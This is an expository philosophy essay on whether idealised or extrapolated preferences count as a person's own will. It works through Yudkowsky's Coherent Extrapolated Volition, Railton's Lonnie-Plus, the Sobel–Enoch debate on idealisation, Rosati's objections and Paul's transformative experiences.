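# Whether Extrapolated Preferences Are a Person's Own Will

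## What it means to extrapolate a person's preferences

An extrapolated preference is what a person would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and had changed in some of the ways they hope to change. Philosophers have mostly used the idea to explain what is good for someone, as opposed to what that person happens to want. The idea is also used in research on artificial intelligence, where a machine that follows requests literally can do great harm if the requests are based on mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky therefore proposed, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), that a very powerful machine should act on what humankind would want after such improvements, wherever those wishes agree. In both uses, somebody has to work out what the improved person would want, and the present person may not like the answer.

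### Fred and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's opening example, one of two boxes, A and B, holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A and asks a friend for that box. The friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Most people would readily say that Fred "really" wants box B, although he asked for box A. This "real" want is Fred's extrapolated volition, which is what he would want under specified improvements. The only improvement here is knowing where the diamond is.

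Yudkowsky gives several reasons why it would be wrong to hand Fred box A. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, and he would look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and asked for box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Had he known where it was, he would have asked for B. Giving him box B seems harmless because all these reasons support it, so nobody has to choose between them. The reasons are different, though, and a helper who cared only about preventing Fred's disappointment could drug him so that he was delighted with an empty box. Fred's wish for "the box containing the diamond" is also one he actually has, whereas the choice of B is one he would make only if he knew more.

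The actual self is the Fred who asks for box A. The idealised self is a hypothetical Fred who knows where the diamond is. The extrapolation procedure is the rule that leads from the actual self to the idealised self. Here, the rule is to add the fact about the diamond and leave everything else alone. The extrapolator is the friend who applies the rule. In the box case, the two Freds are so alike that the step between them is easy to miss, and anyone who doubts the result can check it by opening the box.

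Even here, knowing what Fred wants does not settle what the friend should do. He could hand over box B, explain the mistake, or quietly move the diamond into box A. He could also let Fred miss out on the diamond, to teach him to be more careful.

### A longer extrapolation

Now suppose that Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of computers, and somebody wants to know his volition on a harder question: how should programmers write an AI that is safe for humankind? To answer, Fred would need to learn whole disciplines and new skills rather than a single fact. He would also have to settle moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Yudkowsky estimates that even a successful crash course would take years.

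The modest rule from the box case does not help here, because the extrapolator has to decide what Fred learns, how much cleverer he becomes and when to stop, and nothing Fred has said covers any of it. There may also be more than one answer. Yudkowsky concedes that Freds whose lives had diverged by chance would not write identical code and would probably write different AIs. He also asks whether today's Fred would recognise these learned successors, who have rejected so many of his people's beliefs. Fred could check the box by opening it, but he cannot inspect a design proposed by his educated self and say, "ah yes, that's what I meant".

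Some of what Fred cares about today still applies directly to machines he has never imagined. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wants his family to stay alive, so he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

Calling a procedure an extrapolation of Fred does not make it one. Yudkowsky points out that somebody could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and call the result Fred's volition. A later encyclopedia entry on the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists the permitted directions of change for an individual: more knowledge of facts and consequences, more arguments considered and assessed, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control. This list excludes the potted plant but, as the entry acknowledges, leaves a good deal open. Even "know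 more" seems to depend on value judgments, and more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduced three measures of how an extrapolation can become doubtful. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them, but they remain useful.

Spread is the degree to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable. If somebody has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee, then nobody can predict more firmly than that whether they will want one. Spread may come from true randomness, unknown facts, or a calculation too large for anyone to carry out. A better extrapolator could reduce some of it, but not the part due to true randomness. Extrapolating further can reduce spread or increase it. A person torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move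 to Australia if they were nicer, but somebody unsure what kind of person to become carries that doubt into many later decisions.

Muddle is self-contradiction in a person's preferences. For example, someone might not want a banana if given one, but complain indignantly if denied one. Arbital gives a more realistic example: someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioural economics have produced circular preferences like these. A helper could offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person takes, estimate which they would enjoy most, or just let them choose. The helper could also work out what the person would request after learning that their preferences are circular. But if the answer depends on how someone explains the circularity to them, Arbital recommends going back to one of the simpler methods.

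Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Fred's extrapolated wish for box B is at short distance, since he would agree as soon as he heard the explanation. A medium-distance wish would take long education and argument to explain, but would then seem obvious. At long distance, the actual self finds the wish incomprehensible, which is different from finding it shocking. Yudkowsky imagines remote future selves who set an enormous value on cheesecake for no reason that anyone alive could follow.

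Distance can occur without spread or muddle. Suppose every route of reflection led one person to the cheesecake, with no wavering or contradiction. There would be no spread or muddle, and the extrapolator could report the result with complete confidence, but the person's actual self would still have no idea why they should care.

### Correcting a means and changing an end

In the box case, Fred is mistaken about means. He wants the diamond throughout, and only his belief about where to find it changes. Many extrapolations also change what the person wants for its own sake, and Yudkowsky also uses Fred to illustrate this.

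In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to murder a man called Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. An extrapolator who could inspect Fred's mind would find that his real motive is hatred and his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. Further extrapolation shows that this hope would deepen over the years and that Fred, with his hatred reduced, would repudiate the murder and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and classes this as a medium-distance result.

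In the story, Fred first learns something true about his own motives, which is rather like learning where the diamond is. The extrapolator then turns down his hatred, which is a different kind of change because it teaches him no new fact. Fred had two conflicting ends, to see Steve dead and to be free of hatred, and the procedure keeps the second and sacrifices the first. The justification is that Fred himself wants to be rid of the hatred. Yudkowsky suspects that people who could routinely modify themselves would find this case as simple as the boxes. He may be right, but the same justification would apply to any emotion a person wanted to lose. Yudkowsky does not specify which emotions are good, because that judgment has to come from the person. A Fred who despised his own pity and longed to be free of it would therefore have an idealised self without pity.

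The difference matters most for idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. On this view, friendship is good for Fred because the idealised Fred would value it. Somebody who thinks that friendship is good in itself, whatever anyone feels about it, can agree that a well-informed person would value it, but would say that this person has noticed something that was already true. For an idealizing subjectivist, when a procedure changes Fred's ends there is no independent fact, like the diamond in the box, against which to check the result, so whether the result is right depends entirely on whether the procedure is right.

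### Identity, ownership and authority

People who ask whether an extrapolated preference is "really" someone's own will may be asking any of three questions, and arguments about it often shift from one to another.

The question of identity is whether the idealised self is still me. This is already hard to answer in ordinary life. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew considers adopting a child. Before the adoption he might value remaining child-free more than being a parent, and afterwards he might value being a parent more. He suggests thinking of the person who chooses as a collective made up of at least these two selves. On this view, the later self is a different member of the same collective, so it is still me in one sense but not in another.

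Ownership is the question of whether the idealised self's values are the person's own, or merely values that somebody would find in them after the procedure. A wish has authority when it settles what others may do to a person or on their behalf.

An invented case shows that three questions can have different answers: whether the person with a preference is still the same person, whether the preference is her own, and whether it has authority. Nora refuses a hip operation because she believes it usually fails, but she would agree if she knew the true success rate. The better-informed woman is plainly Nora, and her wish to walk without pain is her own, yet a surgeon may not operate while Nora, in her right mind, is refusing. If the surgeon instead gave her a drug that made her long for surgery, the patient would still be Nora, but the longing would come from the drug. If Nora fell unconscious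 after appointing her sister to decide for her, the sister's decision would have authority even though she is a different person.

Yudkowsky writes that, between human beings, a friend should not extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. If Fred hears the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful machine needs different precautions, because a genie that explained why a wish was deadly and then granted it on Fred's orders would not be helping Fred. Yet he writes that the extrapolated will of humankind would have "no moral authority", and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He therefore proposes letting a machine act on a will that nobody is obliged to agree with.

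### Planted values

Ownership is the hardest of these to judge from the outside. Suppose Tomas and Lena have never thought about the hens that lay their eggs. A year later, both care a great deal about how farmers keep hens. Tomas, who had always disliked cruelty to animals, read an accurate account of the cages and learned of cruelty he hadn't known about. Lena cares because a technician altered her brain while she slept in a laboratory.

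Tomas and Lena now hold the same new value with equal sincerity, and both are glad of what happened to them. A changed person's approval of the process that changed them is self-endorsement. It can't distinguish these two cases, because Lena's approval relies on the value the technician gave her. The cases differ in their history. Tomas's concern grew out of something he already cared about, combined with a fact, while Lena's is a planted value, one that comes from the extrapolator or the procedure rather than the person.

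Most cases are less stark, and later arguments about tests for planted values depend on them. Suppose a friend chose what Tomas read, all of it true, knowing exactly how it would affect him. An extrapolator who decides what an idealised self learns, and in what order, is in that friend's position. The person with the circular pizza preferences is a small example. If the wording of the explanation determines which topping they end up wanting, whoever chose the wording supplied part of the preference.

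*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper on AI and moral philosophy, states the worry in general form. It argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how they change. It warns that a system might cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. A machine that kept Tomas from ever learning about the cages would have failed him in the second way.

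Writers answer these questions in four ways. Some hold that the idealised self speaks for the person, since it wants what the person's own standards lead to once ignorance and error are removed. Others hold that a self so heavily altered is someone else, whose wishes bind the actual self no more than a stranger's would. A third group holds that new values belong to a person only if that person reached them in the right way. A fourth denies that there is a finished set of values to work out, because people make their values by choosing, and no extrapolator can choose for them.

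## The view that the idealised self speaks for the person

Those who think the idealised self speaks for the person see extrapolation as an extension of how people ordinarily change their minds when they learn more. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. If she found this out in time, she would probably stop wanting the wedding, and she would have changed her own mind; nobody would say that a stranger had overruled her.

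The alternative is to let a person's present attitudes determine what is right or wrong for them, for example by holding that an act is wrong for someone exactly when that person disapproves of it. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that nobody could then be mistaken. People's views could never improve, and they would have no reason to think anything over. Yet people do think things over, hoping to get something right.

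### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) developed the idea with the case of Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear liquids would soon help, though he finds them distasteful.

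Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, makes no mistakes in reasoning from ends to means, and knows everything about Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings. Lonnie-Plus is given no new aims, although his aims may change as a result of what he knows.

Railton sets aside what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because Lonnie's needs may differ. Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, for example, because he already has all of it, but Lonnie might benefit from learning something. Railton instead asks what the idealised self would want his actual self to want if he were to find himself in the actual self's condition and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus, imagining himself in Lonnie's place, would want to want clear liquids, or at least to act in a way that led him to drink them. That is why clear liquids are good for Lonnie and milk is not, whatever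 he craves.

For Railton, Lonnie's interest in clear liquids consists of facts about Lonnie, such as his dehydration, his tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the effects of the drinks he can get. Railton calls these facts the "reduction basis". Lonnie-Plus would choose clear liquids because of these facts, but his choice doesn't create the interest. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to an ideally informed person estimating the chance that a piece of uranium will decay at a certain rate. If the chance is one in five, that person will estimate one in five, but the estimate doesn't determine the chance.

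A second traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear liquids, drinks them and feels better. Railton attributes the difference to Tad's wants fitting his interests better. Even if Lonnie convinced himself that milk was good for him, he would still feel listless after drinking it.

Railton also accepts the uncomfortable result that things others find wrong or repulsive may be good for some people because of how those people are made. He would rather call such things immoral or ugly than rule out in advance that they could be part of anyone's good. On his account, the idealised self still speaks for a person whose good includes them.

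### An adviser and an example

Lonnie-Plus serves as Lonnie's adviser, not as an example for him to follow. *Internal Reasons* (Smith 1995) defends this arrangement with the case of a squash player who wants to hit his opponent after a humiliating defeat. A fully rational version of the player would feel no such rage, and would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player did the same, he would be furious and within reach of the man he wants to hit. A fully rational adviser would take his temper into account and tell him to leave the court.

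*Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational* (Johnson 1997) distinguishes two models of reasons. On the example model, people have reason to do what they would be motivated to do if they were rational. On the advice model, they have reason to do what they would advise themselves to do if they were rational. Johnson defends the example model and thinks it can accommodate Smith's criticisms.

Johnson also poses a dilemma for Smith, who wants to respect internalism, the requirement that a person's reasons connect with what could motivate that person. Johnson argues that this connection is lost if reasons depend on advice, and that if Smith restores it, his model becomes the example model. Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, replies that the adviser is so closely tied to the actual agent's psychology that it can supply only internal reasons.

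Johnson's dilemma bears on ownership because good advice can come from anyone. A coach who had seen the squash player lose before might also tell him to go straight to the changing room, and that advice would suit the player without being his own opinion. The idealised self should differ from the coach in that its concerns grew out of the player's. The adviser model does not establish this by itself, because it ensures only that the advice fits the person who has to follow it.

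### Yudkowsky's formula for one person

Railton's idealised self has more knowledge and better reasoning. Yudkowsky's formula includes both and adds several clauses. He wrote it for humankind, but most of it applies to a single person.

Under the "knew more" clause, Fred gets box B, but the clause is harder to apply if Fred is stubborn. He might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, and refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, yet still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled in that case.

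"Thought faster" covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week's thought would see and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to thinking better, with more computing power or more neurons. The person wants the banana throughout, so this clause, like "knew more", mostly corrects the person's choice of means.

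The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" lets extrapolation change a person's ends, and Fred's wish to kill Steve tests whether the result is still his own will. In the simpler version of the case, Fred consciously believes that murder is wrong but has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve. Yudkowsky says that killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not be helping Fred. In the harder version, Fred has decided on the murder and mistakes his hatred for public spirit. The argument that the extrapolated will is Fred's own then rests on his hope of one day hating nobody.

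Fred's hope rests partly on a myth, because he expects to grow into a celestial being of pure energy, and no such beings exist. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred keeps this hope after he learns that the myth is false. If he had lost the hope as soon as he learned this, the extrapolator would have much less right to claim his permission for altering his feelings.

A defender of ownership would stress that all the materials came from Fred. He already believed that hatred never justifies killing, and he had the hope, which survived when a factual error was corrected. The extrapolator did not add a rule against murder. Yudkowsky writes that people may want things they do not want to want, and he distinguishes the "human", which people are, from the "humane", which they wish they were.

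The phrase "had grown up farther together" brings other people into the extrapolation. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person Fred would become by making all his decisions alone in a padded cell, because Fred will live among others. The extrapolator therefore has to model Fred's dealings with them, though it may leave out influences not worth following, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. As a result, an idealised Fred contains a good deal that did not start in Fred. This alone is no objection to calling the idealised values Fred's own, since friends shape everyone's values.

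The next two clauses restrict the result to cases where "the extrapolation converges" and "our wishes cohere". Convergence matters even for one person. If Fred's future depends on a decision he has not yet made, the extrapolator should leave his options open and wait for him to decide. Coherence is about agreement between people, but a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

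The last two clauses apply the procedure to itself. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that the procedure counts only the desires the person would want counted. The extrapolator determines whether Fred wants a given desire included before it works out his extrapolated volition. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

These two clauses do the most to make the extrapolated will Fred's own, since they give him a say over the rule as well as the result. But they don't specify which version of Fred decides whether his hatred should count. On a bad evening, the actual Fred might well say that it should. If the extrapolator consults a calmer Fred instead, it has already begun to idealise him.

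### Changing the beliefs and running the model again

Arbital explains the basic mechanism with an errand. A friend asks for orange juice from the refrigerator, which has lemonade but no orange juice, so the helper brings lemonade. The helper has modelled the friend's mind and way of deciding, imagined that mind with better information about the refrigerator, and predicted what it would ask for.

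The same steps work for Fred and the boxes. The extrapolator builds a model that predicts Fred's actual choice, box A. Within the model, it separates Fred's belief about where the diamond is from his wish to have it. It then replaces the false belief, keeps the wish and runs the model again, which now predicts that Fred would choose box B. This requires separating beliefs cleanly from values, which may be hard to do in a human mind.

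Arbital gives two further examples in which the person would need more than a fact about a refrigerator. Someone wants revenge on the Capulet family but would change their mind after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone else campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes they do so out of goodness. If they could read a printout of their own emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would reconsider. The extrapolator adds arguments to the model in the first case and self-knowledge in the second.

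The person's own values are supposed to determine the result of extrapolation, even when a helper might do better by some other measure. Arbital counts serving a vegetarian pepperoni pizza because they would enjoy the taste most as unhelpful. A procedure that maximised the person's enjoyment could use as detailed a model of them as extrapolation does, but it would not be extrapolating their volition.

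### The argument for ownership

The argument for ownership is that the person supplies everything that sets the direction of the extrapolated preferences, while the extrapolator adds only facts and computing power. If Lonnie had a different body or different tastes, Lonnie-Plus would advise something else, so Railton sees no need to assume that everyone has the same basic interests. The advice may surprise Lonnie, but a doctor's account of his kidneys could also surprise him and still be about him.

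The way people treat their own doubts also supports this view. Railton describes someone who wants a thing and wonders whether it is really good for them. Usually they suspect that they know too little, or that a few striking features have captivated them. If they learned that, with full information, they would still want themselves to want it, the worry would ease. If they learned the opposite, they would feel this as a reason not to act on the desire, even if it remained. Railton concedes that neither logic nor reason may require this response and that it may be "merely psychological". That is almost an advantage for the claim that the idealised self speaks for the person, because it means the person already gives weight to that self without philosophical argument.

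*How to be a Subjectivist* (Sobel 2017) quotes a later essay in which Railton adds that what is valuable for someone must be something they would find at least somewhat compelling if they were rational and aware. Railton says any other account would give "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Sobel is persuaded but admits that opponents could reasonably refuse to start from this premise. He thinks it is much harder to deny for matters of taste, where chocolate ice cream can be better for a person than vanilla only if that person in some way likes it better.

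The argument needs to show more than that the output is a function of the person's psychology. The waving leaves of Yudkowsky's potted plant could also be computed from a scan of Fred's brain, and a function can ignore most of its input. Some philosophers expect that the wishes of all fully rational people would converge on being moral. If this happened whatever each person had started with, the idealised Fred would reject the murder, but so would anyone else's idealised self, and Fred's hope of outgrowing hatred would have played no part. Sobel doubts that such convergence would occur, because immorality seems to him mean and selfish but not necessarily incoherent.

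Philosophers have also idealised people in very different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists full information, vivid awareness, faultless deliberation from existing motives, "cognitive psychotherapy" and ideal virtue, among others. Faultless deliberation starts from Fred's own motives, whereas ideal virtue brings in a standard that may have nothing to do with him.

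Sobel handles this by distinguishing procedural from substantive idealisation. Substantive idealisation requires the person to want whatever deserves to be wanted. Procedural idealisation may require coherent preferences or accurate expectations, but it does not rule out any object of desire in advance. Sobel sees that this condition is too weak, since a rule that counted only the desires people have on Tuesdays, or on heroin, would also meet it. He therefore adds that the procedure must bring out what the person really cares about.

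Some theories hold that what is good for a person is what he would want after full and coherent reflection. A standard objection is that someone might still want, above all, to count blades of grass, and it is hard to believe that such a life would be good for him. It is much easier to believe that the wish is his own. The appeal to idealised preferences may therefore be easier to defend as an account of a person's own will than as an account of his good.

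### Enoch's watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies a subjectivist in idealising anyone. He begins with the example of someone who wants to know the time. That person has good reason to charge their watch's battery and clean its mechanism, because a watch in good order is more likely to show the right time. This makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and charging the battery would achieve nothing.

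Idealising subjectivists claim that a person's responses make things valuable for that person. Enoch argues that they therefore cannot justify idealising by saying that informed responses are more likely to be right about value, because on their theory there is no independent value to be right about. If they treat the idealised self as a good detector of value, they have a reason to idealise but have given up subjectivism. If they stick to actual desires, they have to say that milk is good for Lonnie.

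Sobel reports that Enoch considers other ways a subjectivist could defend idealising desires. One is to say that idealised desires give better answers. Enoch replies that many possible theories would fit the right answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Another is to point to ordinary practice, since people who are unsure about an option try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is a truth about value to discover.

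Enoch concedes that his objection does not defeat a subjectivist who grants that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offers an improved replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. Sobel observes that many leading defenders of idealisation, including Railton, presented their theories in this spirit.

### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks Enoch missed the obvious reason for idealising, which is to give people an accurate picture of what they are choosing. He gives the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can run the test double-blind, without aiming for a particular winner. They are trying to find out accurately what each flavour is like for this person, and they can do so without believing that there is a correct favourite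 independent of what the person likes.

So the procedure has an independent fact to track, as there is with the watch, though the fact is about the option, not its value. Sobel argues that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not for the option as it is. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants a marriage that isn't available. Informed desires are "more genuinely for their object", and Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they say they did not "really" want something.

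He also rejects the idea that loyalty to the actual self requires loyalty to its actual desires. People arriving in a strange town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be weird to refuse to ask because the resulting desires might be alien. People are also already alienated from some of the actual desires that Enoch would have subjectivists honour. They may identify far more with what they would want if they knew more.

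### How far the reply succeeds

Sobel has shown that a subjectivist can have a reason to idealise. The ice-cream test is a good counterexample to the idea, suggested by Enoch's watch example, that only value itself is worth getting right. Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dorsey has since argued that subjectivism does call for idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

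The reply is weakest where information changes what a person wants for its own sake. In the ice-cream test, the person presumably already wanted a flavour they would enjoy, so the testers were only helping them find it. Sobel answers that Enoch cannot make this complaint, because Enoch also objects to information about means. That answer works against Enoch, but another critic could accept corrections about means and still ask why a new ultimate desire should count for more than the old one.

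Sobel's answer would be that the old desire was for something falsely imagined. That is often true, but a woman might love oysters until somebody shows her a vivid film of an oyster's digestive system. If she had no false beliefs about oysters and knew what eating them was like, it seems wrong to say that she never really wanted them. Sobel's reason for idealising supports telling people what their options would be like. It gives less support to Railton's idealised self, who knows everything, because some of that knowledge may change desires without correcting any mistake. Sobel had also argued in 1994 that no single mind could take in all the lives it would have to compare.

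Railton can give a different answer. On his account, Lonnie-Plus is like a well-kept watch because he detects facts about Lonnie that already existed, and it makes sense to improve an instrument that does this. But a critic can then ask why those facts amount to an interest of Lonnie's and not just a medical condition. Railton identifies them as the facts that would lead Lonnie-Plus to give his advice, so Enoch can ask again why we should idealise. Railton does suggest that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs might one day make the imaginary Lonnie-Plus unnecessary.

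Fred's hatred is harder still for Sobel's defence. A Fred who hates Steve could understand the murder and its consequences with perfect accuracy, and want it all the more. His desire would then be for its object as it really is. The reason for discounting it has to come from his hope of becoming someone who hates nobody, which is a desire about his own desires. Sobel mentions in a footnote that Smith had already questioned this step in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith argued that a theory that bases reasons on desires has no ground for preferring a desire about desires to whichever desire is stronger. Under Yudkowsky's formula, Fred's hope takes priority over his hatred, and the demand for accurate information does not explain why it should.

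## The view that the idealised self is someone else

Defenders of the idealised self assume that it is still the same person. Nobody would doubt this in the case of Fred and the two boxes, because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs from the actual Fred by only one belief. It becomes more doubtful as the changes add up. An extrapolator might give Fred complete knowledge of every life open to him, feelings he has never been able to have, and a mind many times larger than his own. Critics think that at some point the resulting person is no longer Fred, and that the extrapolated wishes are therefore someone else's.

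Murphy (1999) likens the worry to an older dispute about John Rawls, who defended principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Some of Rawls's critics thought that people who knew so little about their circumstances could not make decisions. Others asked why an agreement between imaginary people should bind real ones. Both objections also apply to an idealised self.

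### Sobel's four objections

Fifteen years before he defended idealising, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) against theories that identify a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want. His objections are also a problem for Yudkowsky's proposal, since extrapolating one person's volition looks much like consulting that person's informed self. One answer, adapted from an idea of Nick Bostrom's, is to replace the single idealised self with a parliament. The extrapolator simulates many versions of the person, starting from different ages and following different routes, and gives some of them seats. The members then vote and bargain to reach a decision.

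Sobel's first objection is that a person has too many idealised selves. Suppose a woman longs at twenty to sail round the world, and at sixty wants mainly to stay near her grandchildren. Full information might make both wishes clearer without bringing them closer together, and the theory has no rule for choosing which age's wishes to idealise. Picking one age looks arbitrary, and combining the two requires some way to weigh the younger woman's wishes against the older woman's. The two might agree if they were fully informed, but someone would have to show that they would.

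A parliament delivers a single verdict, but it may be a compromise that no member wanted, in which case no version of the woman willed it. The members also might not be loyal to her. They might prolong the debate because they cease to exist when it ends, or vote for whichever life would make her most like themselves. They might even decide that they have no special connection to her and choose whatever would be most amusing to watch. Anyone who takes these possibilities seriously is already thinking of the members as other people.

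Sobel's next two objections concern how an idealised self could learn what it needs to know. He thinks that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to judge another life properly. *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's summary of the argument, distinguishes two kinds of judge. A "serial" judge lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. This judge fails because someone who remembers earlier marriages cannot find out what it is like to marry for the first time. An "amnesia" judge forgets each life before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

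Sobel finds the amnesia judge more promising but still sees two problems. Suddenly remembering a life, alongside a thousand others, is very different from living it, so the judge may misjudge lives it has led. The judge may also go mad. Stipulating that it stays sane may not help, because anyone who came through such a process sane might be too unlike the original person to set the standard for that person's good.

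Each member of the parliament lives only one life, so amnesia isn't needed, but no member has the experience to compare that life with all the others. And if most of the lives open to someone would drive them insane, most of the parliament's randomly chosen members would be insane.

Gwern objects instead to Sobel's demand that the judge never err, which no ethical system could meet. A judge who may make mistakes may also work with incomplete knowledge. Gwern describes two theses from 2006 that take this more relaxed view. Campbell compares lives in pairs and adds up points, which should rank them accurately, if not with perfect precision. Tupa thinks a judge could assess a life from facts about it, without taking up the viewpoint of the person living it. That may be good enough for an extrapolator who wants a reasonable estimate of what would be good for someone. But it does little to show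 that the judgment is the person's own, because anyone with the facts could be Tupa's judge.

Sobel's last objection is that an idealised self, accustomed to perfection, might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. Someone whose mind was sharp before an accident might judge their reduced life the same way, by comparing it with what they had lost. The parliament does not obviously help, since its members could share this bias.

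One possible reply is that the bias arises because people typically feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. This tendency can produce circular preferences, so an extrapolator would probably have to remove it anyway. Another reply is that an idealised self would surely recommend raising the ordinary person to its own level before it recommended death. This would not reassure someone who doubts that the raised being would be them, because they might see the improvement as equivalent to death.

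Much of this rests on Sobel's claim, quoted by Murphy, that the limitations full information removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A man may treasure an evening with his elderly father partly because he does not know how many more there will be. If the extrapolator removes that ignorance, it may also remove some of what made the evening matter to him.

### Rosati's adviser without a character

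Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that no single viewpoint could let a person judge all their options well. She is responding to the everyday thought that people could do this if they had enough information about all of their options at once.

Norlin (1995), who reviewed her paper, explains the difficulty by comparing the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Someone who eats licorice ice cream ends up with the same tastes as if they had eaten peach, but choosing a life often changes a person's tastes. Someone might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity, and so between developing certain sensibilities and suppressing them. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have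 to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring one life to the other. Sobel's later ice-cream test avoids the problem only because the taster stays the same throughout.

Rosati also argues that what is good for people must connect with what they care about, and that an adviser may care about other things. Norlin's example is a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. If the woman herself has no empathy, the adviser's plea for tact may not move her. Somebody who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of them wants it.

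Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible rather than very hard to imagine, and thinks that whether people would care about its wishes is an empirical question. According to Gwern, Beaulieu answers in a thesis on Rosati that a good enough memory would let an adviser appreciate viewpoints it no longer holds. That seems right for viewpoints the person once had. A man of sixty can remember how much a playground insult hurt at seven, although he would no longer arrange his life around avoiding one. But he now weighs the insult as a man of sixty, and Rosati's adviser has no age or temperament to weigh it from.

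Norlin suggests a more limited idealised self, which would know only what the person was capable of knowing. Rosati might accept this, since her arguments apply to a self that knows everything there is to know. The limit would rule out minds of a wholly different kind, but it might still allow very large changes, since the hunter-gatherer Fred could presumably learn computer science, given enough years.

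### Experiences that change what someone values

Ordinary people face a version of Rosati's problem whenever they make a choice that will change them. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change people in this way transformative, and *Choosing to be changed* (McQueen, 2017) sets out Paul's argument. An experience can transform someone epistemically, by teaching them what they could not have learned without it, as when a blind person sees for the first time. It can also transform someone personally, by changing their preferences or the kind of person they are. Having a child often does both. Prospective parents cannot decide in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and picking the one they would most like to live through, because they do not know what parenthood will be like for them or what they will want once they are parents.

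McQueen gives the example of Julia, a doctor from a small English town who is deciding whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. An extrapolator could model her after a year there and predict that she would be glad she went. Some of Paul's critics think that other people's testimony can already provide some of this information. But after a year in Syria, Julia would be judging by preferences she acquired there, and if she stayed at home, she might be equally glad that she had stayed. Predicting both reactions would tell her how she would feel, but not which future self represents what she wants now.

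The same difficulty affects the extrapolation itself. Acquiring full information would teach a person things they could not have learned otherwise and would probably change what they wanted, so it would be about as transformative as any experience could be. The idealised self would then be related to the actual self much as a parent is to their earlier, childless self.

Paul's solution is to choose such an experience in order to discover who one will become. If Julia goes to Syria for that reason, the decision is hers, whatever she comes to value there. But this does not entitle an extrapolator to treat the values she would acquire in Syria as hers if she has never been there. McQueen thinks discovery should often count for little, and that Julia should ask what her present values, commitments and roles require of her. She can then justify her decision without considering what any later self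 would value.

### Galaxy Joe

Parents and returning doctors are still recognisably human, but a being with full information might not be, because no human brain could hold it all. One philosopher who finds idealizing subjectivism attractive has imagined his own idealised self as "galaxy Joe", who has a brain the size of a galaxy. When Joe asks to see galaxy Joe's ideal world, he is shown intricate patterns of light bouncing between microscopic mirrored machines, which are computing something for which humans have no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, or perhaps abstract jazz, though it probably isn't conscious. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, whose appeal he can see for himself, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

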